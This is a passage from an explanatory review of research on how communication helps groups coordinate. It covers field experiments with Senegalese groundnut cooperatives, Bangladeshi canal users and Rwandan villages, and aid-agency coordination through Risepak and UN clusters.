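| Same, cooperatives' own records | 27% | +15 points (could be chance) |
| Farmer's total groundnut revenue, survey | 234,000 francs | +8,000 francs (could be chance) |

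The announcements doubled or quadrupled joint sales, depending on the source. These averages include the roughly 40% of members who skipped the meeting, so the effect on those who attended may be larger.

Even so, farmers sold far less through the group than they had planned. In cooperatives where enumerators did not announce members' plans, members planned to sell 830 kg each through the group but sold 40 kg, according to the survey. Where enumerators announced the plans, members planned to sell about 1,000 kg each and sold about 160 kg. Hearing the plans still seems to have persuaded some farmers that others would sell through the group too.

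The survey suggests that detail helped. Announcing only the total raised sales by 77 kg per farmer, adding the distribution raised them by 169 kg, and separating leaders from ordinary members raised them by 121 kg. In the cooperatives' records, the increases were 95, 117 and 177 kg, which ranks the announcements differently, so the trial does not establish which works best. Aflagah and colleagues registered the trial in July 2019, five years after collecting the last data, so the registration cannot show which comparisons they had planned.

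### Why larger cooperatives gained more

The announcements worked mainly in large groups. In the games, hearing the plans added about 0.6 chips per player to an average of roughly three in groups of 20, but added nothing in groups of ten. This difference is no longer significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. In the trial's survey data, the gain grew by 7 kg per farmer with each extra member. On that estimate, announcements did nothing in a cooperative of 11 members and added about 94 kg per farmer in one of 24, the median size.

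Aflagah and colleagues think larger groups have more strategic uncertainty for communication to remove. Their best evidence comes from games in which groups of 10 and 20 needed the same total number of chips. Groups of 20 should reach that total more easily and so need less help, but they gained about 0.8 chips more per player than groups of 10 from hearing the plans, a borderline statistically significant difference.

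But a group of 20 also hears more encouraging totals, because it can reach 40 chips if everyone plans to send two, while a group of ten needs everyone to plan four. When the threshold per person was the same, the extra gain in large groups fell to 0.5 chips, which could easily be chance. In the trial, too, large cooperatives announced larger totals. Where members heard the plans, each extra tonne in the total was associated with 1 to 4 kg more in sales per farmer, depending on which other characteristics the researchers controlled for. Where members did not hear the plans, larger totals were not associated with higher sales. Large cooperatives may therefore have gained more partly because they announced more impressive totals.

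Feltovich and Grossman found the reverse in their stag hunt, where suggestions had less effect as groups grew, even when every member's suggestion was sent. Part of the difference may be that their players suggested what everyone should do, while the Senegalese farmers stated what they themselves would do.

### Did the farmers earn more?

The trial found no clear increase in average revenue. The estimate of 8,000 francs is so imprecise that the true effect could be anything from a loss of about 40% of revenue to a gain of almost 50%. A large gain was unlikely because the extra 121 kg is only about 7% of an average harvest. Even if the cooperative had sold it for a fifth more than a trader would pay, the whole harvest would have been worth less than 2% more.

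The 2019 paper reports weak evidence that farmers with little land gained income. In a simple comparison, the estimated gain is large for the smallest farms and disappears at around four hectares, about the average farm size. Once the researchers control for other characteristics of the farmers and their groups, the gain for small farms shrinks by two-thirds and is no longer statistically significant. When Aflagah, Bernard and Viceisza (2022) published the study in a journal, they left incomes out of the abstract.

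Playing the game also changed behaviour, although the experimenters had never mentioned groundnuts. In cooperatives that heard nothing about members' plans, members randomly picked to play later sold 74 kg more groundnuts through the group than other members, who averaged 11 kg. The players may have understood the problem better, or come to expect more of the neighbours they had played with.

If a short meeting can do this much, it is odd that the cooperatives had not tried it themselves. Aflagah and colleagues suggest that farmers may be more willing to reveal their plans, and to believe the plans collected from others, when an outsider runs the process rather than a neighbour with a possible hidden agenda. That would be a good reason to use a mediator, but outsiders made every announcement in the trial, so it cannot show whether a local leader would have done worse.

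### A canal game in Bangladesh

In coastal Bangladesh, villagers depend on drainage canals that fill with silt unless people maintain them. Mitra, Buisson and Bastakoti (2017), in *Enhancing coordination in water management through communication tools*, used a threshold public goods game there to test leadership and several forms of talk. The players were 100 farmers from five villages, in ten groups of ten.

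Each player had ten tokens. If the group contributed 55, everyone received 20 more tokens, and if it fell short, everyone received ten. In a second stage, each player received ten new tokens. Groups that had succeeded faced the same terms again. For groups that had failed, the threshold rose to 75 and the payment for missing it fell to five, much as a neglected canal becomes more expensive to repair.

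Each group played the game without communication and under three of four other procedures, with three rounds of each. Under one, a volunteer contributed first and the others saw the amount. Under another, players wrote down what they intended to give, and the organisers read out the amounts and the total without names. Some groups held an open discussion among all ten members, and others split into two halves that talked separately. The percentages and counts below are reported by Mitra and colleagues or calculated from their figures.

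| | Rounds played | Reached 55 tokens in the first stage | Average first-stage contribution | Reached 75 tokens after failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | 31 | 61% | 5.7 | 1 of 12 |
| Volunteer contributes first | 27 | 85% | 5.9 | 0 of 4 |
| Written intentions read out | 27 | 81% | 5.8 | 1 of 5 |
| Open talk in two halves | 15 | 67% | 5.6 | 2 of 5 |
| Open talk among all ten | 15 | 87% | 5.8 | 1 of 2 |

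Groups needed an average of 5.5 tokens per person and gave more than that under every procedure, including silence. The silent groups failed because their totals varied, not because their members were less generous. Players could give only whole tokens, so they could not split the total equally, and some had to give six while others gave five. Talking seems to have helped people coordinate their contributions without increasing them.

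Mitra and colleagues describe the first-stage gains from a leader, written intentions and whole-group talk as significant at the 1% level, which is hard to reconcile with so few rounds. A simple test comparing rounds gives a p-value of about 0.04 for the leader and 0.08 for whole-group talk. Even that test treats three rounds played by the same ten people as independent. When the researchers accounted for the same groups playing repeatedly, whole-group talk still raised players' earnings significantly, by about 6 tokens on a base of 39, but the gain of nearly 5 tokens from having a leader could be due to chance.

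Letting the two halves of a group talk separately did not significantly raise the success rate. Members could agree on what their own half would give but could not find out what the other half had agreed. If this is the reason, a village whose neighbourhoods meet separately would need someone to tell each neighbourhood what the others have agreed to give.

The paper's main conclusion is that only open discussion among the whole group can restore coordination after a failure. There is little evidence for this, since the 50% success rate for whole-group discussion in the table's last column is one success in two attempts. We can be more confident that early success tends to last, because groups that reached the first threshold also reached the second more than 80% of the time under every procedure.

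The farmers played for money with neutral tokens, and nobody measured whether they later did more work on their canals. In the discussions afterwards, many said that villages needed regular open meetings, but that a third party such as local government would have to start them.

*Effective community mobilization* (2025) describes an experiment in Mali designed to measure what a facilitator adds to discussion. Villagers each had one token to keep or invest in a public good. They played without talking, after five minutes of free discussion, and after a discussion led by a randomly chosen participant. The experimenter told this person which actions would earn the group the most and asked them to pass that on. The difference between the two discussions therefore measures the effect of a speaker who has been told the best actions, not of a neutral chair who helps the group work them out.

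### Advice that travelled between Rwandan villages

Unplanned conversations can also change contributions. In 2013, researchers ran a linear public goods game in 150 villages in the Rusizi district of Rwanda, as part of a larger study of health programmes. In each village, 12 people received 400 Rwandan francs each, more than a day's income for 45% of the district's population. They decided privately how much to put into a common fund, which the researchers tripled and divided equally, so the giver got back a quarter of each franc contributed.

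In one village, all 12 players gave the maximum. When the surprised researchers asked why, a woman said that a friend in a neighbouring village, who had played two days earlier, had advised her to do so, and that she had told the others. Coutts (2019), in *Identifying communication spillovers in lab in the field experiments*, then checked whether this had happened elsewhere. He compared 73 villages that were within 1.75 km of an earlier game in a neighbouring village with 74 that were not.

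People in villages with such a neighbour gave 270 francs on average, against 240 in the others. That is three or four extra 100-franc coins per group of 12. Coutts puts the increase at 11 to 14% after matching villages on everything the trip planner knew when he chose the order of visits, such as size, distance from the base and number of nearby study villages. The increase shrank with distance from the neighbour and was no longer significant beyond 2.5 km.

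Nobody randomised the order of visits, so the comparison depends on the matching. Villages with an earlier neighbour also had twice as many study villages nearby, though the result held when Coutts compared only villages with the same number nearby. He also simulated 10,000 random orders of visits, and the actual estimate was larger than 99% of the simulated ones. The evidence for a spillover is fairly strong, but there is much less evidence about what people told each other, because nobody recorded it except in that one village.

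The increase came entirely from people whom Coutts classified as conditional cooperators, based on how they changed their contributions in a second round after seeing the first result. This fits the idea that talk works by raising expectations, since a selfish player who learned more about the game should have given less. It is also a reason for caution when comparing villages, as in the Honduran study, because neighbours who pass on advice can make a village look more cooperative than it would have been without the advice.

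### Why aid agencies stopped reporting to Risepak

Like the two funders in Halonen-Akatwijuka and Park's model, aid agencies in the same disaster zone have money to spend and several places to spend it, and some may favour one place over another. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Park motivate their theory with the October 2005 earthquake in Pakistan, after which some villages received many consignments of aid and others none.

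Economists and their colleagues in Pakistan and abroad responded with a public website called Risepak. According to Harvard University's *Relief System for Earthquakes*, it went live on 19 October and combined data on damage and relief for more than 4,000 villages. Agencies were supposed to report where they had sent aid, look up which villages others had missed, and go there next.

The website won an international award in 2006 but soon declined. Government Technology's *RISEPAK* quotes a World Bank report that 53 agencies supplied information at first because volunteers asked them to, not because they saw how it would help them. The agencies did not send updates, so the data went out of date. The project's coordinator also complained that the government would not release its satellite images and geological reports.

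Halonen-Akatwijuka and Park argue that an open platform fails because an agency that cares most about one valley would claim to favour another. They propose a coordinator who collects the agencies' reports privately and publishes only part of the information.

Risepak illustrates this theory only loosely and does not test it. The model predicts that messages will be worthless, but the agencies sent useful ones and then stopped. In the model, messages are also claims about preferences that nobody can check, whereas Risepak asked what agencies had delivered to particular villages, which the villagers could confirm.

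The World Bank gives a simpler explanation. An agency does the work of filing a report but most of the benefit goes to others, so the shared data are themselves a public good that each agency would like others to supply. Eftekhar's *Beyond the Visual* (2021) argues that organisations avoid coordinating because it dilutes the attention each receives. It describes a study of 23 humanitarian organisations over ten years, which found that media coverage raised donations from individuals in the same year and grants from institutions in the next, but the study did not measure data sharing. The World Economic Forum's *In a humanitarian crisis, sharing data can save lives* (2016) blames the lack of sharing on confusing and sometimes contradictory laws.

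These explanations call for different remedies. If agencies fear how others will use what they report, a coordinator who promises confidentiality should receive more reports. If reporting is just unpaid work for other people's benefit, confidentiality will change little, and agencies need a reason to report, such as a donor that insists on it. The World Bank report recommended a permanent national institution with the authority to discipline the organisations involved. Researchers could compare these remedies by promising confidentiality to some agencies, chosen at random, and paying others to report.

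### Clusters as coarse filters

The United Nations coordinates most large relief operations through *clusters*, a system it first used after the same earthquake. Each cluster brings together the organisations working in one sector, such as health, shelter or food, under a lead agency that cannot give the others orders. Coordinators collect reports from members and publish "Who does What Where" tables, which typically list the organisations active in each district and sector.

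These tables give only a rough picture of aid coverage, because they leave out most of what an agency knows about its own plans and budget. They can show that nobody is providing shelter in a district. But if a table lists two organisations there, a third cannot tell whether those two brought 50 tents or 5,000, so a half-served district can look the same as a fully served one.

The tables also withhold different information than the theorem's mediator does. The mediator never reveals which area a funder favours, whereas a "Who does What Where" table shows where each organisation works and omits the amounts. The table may still be useful, since it records activities that others can see on the ground, but the theorem gives no reason to think the table omits the right information.

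Eftekhar and his co-authors argue that bureaucracy slows centralised clusters, that loose connections weaken decentralised ones, and that small local organisations are marginalised. They offer these criticisms as observations and do not measure how often clusters leave gaps or duplicate aid.

Alwihda Info's *Les États-Unis appuient les réformes de l'ONU pour une aide humanitaire optimisée* (2026) reports that a US official told the UN's Economic and Social Council in June 2026 that the United States supports two current UN reforms, the Humanitarian Reset and UN80, and wants agencies to integrate their data and supply chains. Shared supply chains might matter more than shared data, because an organisation that ships through a common system leaves a record of what it sent whether or not it files a report. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Park's argument against open platforms applies to claims that nobody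 can check, so it would not apply to these records.
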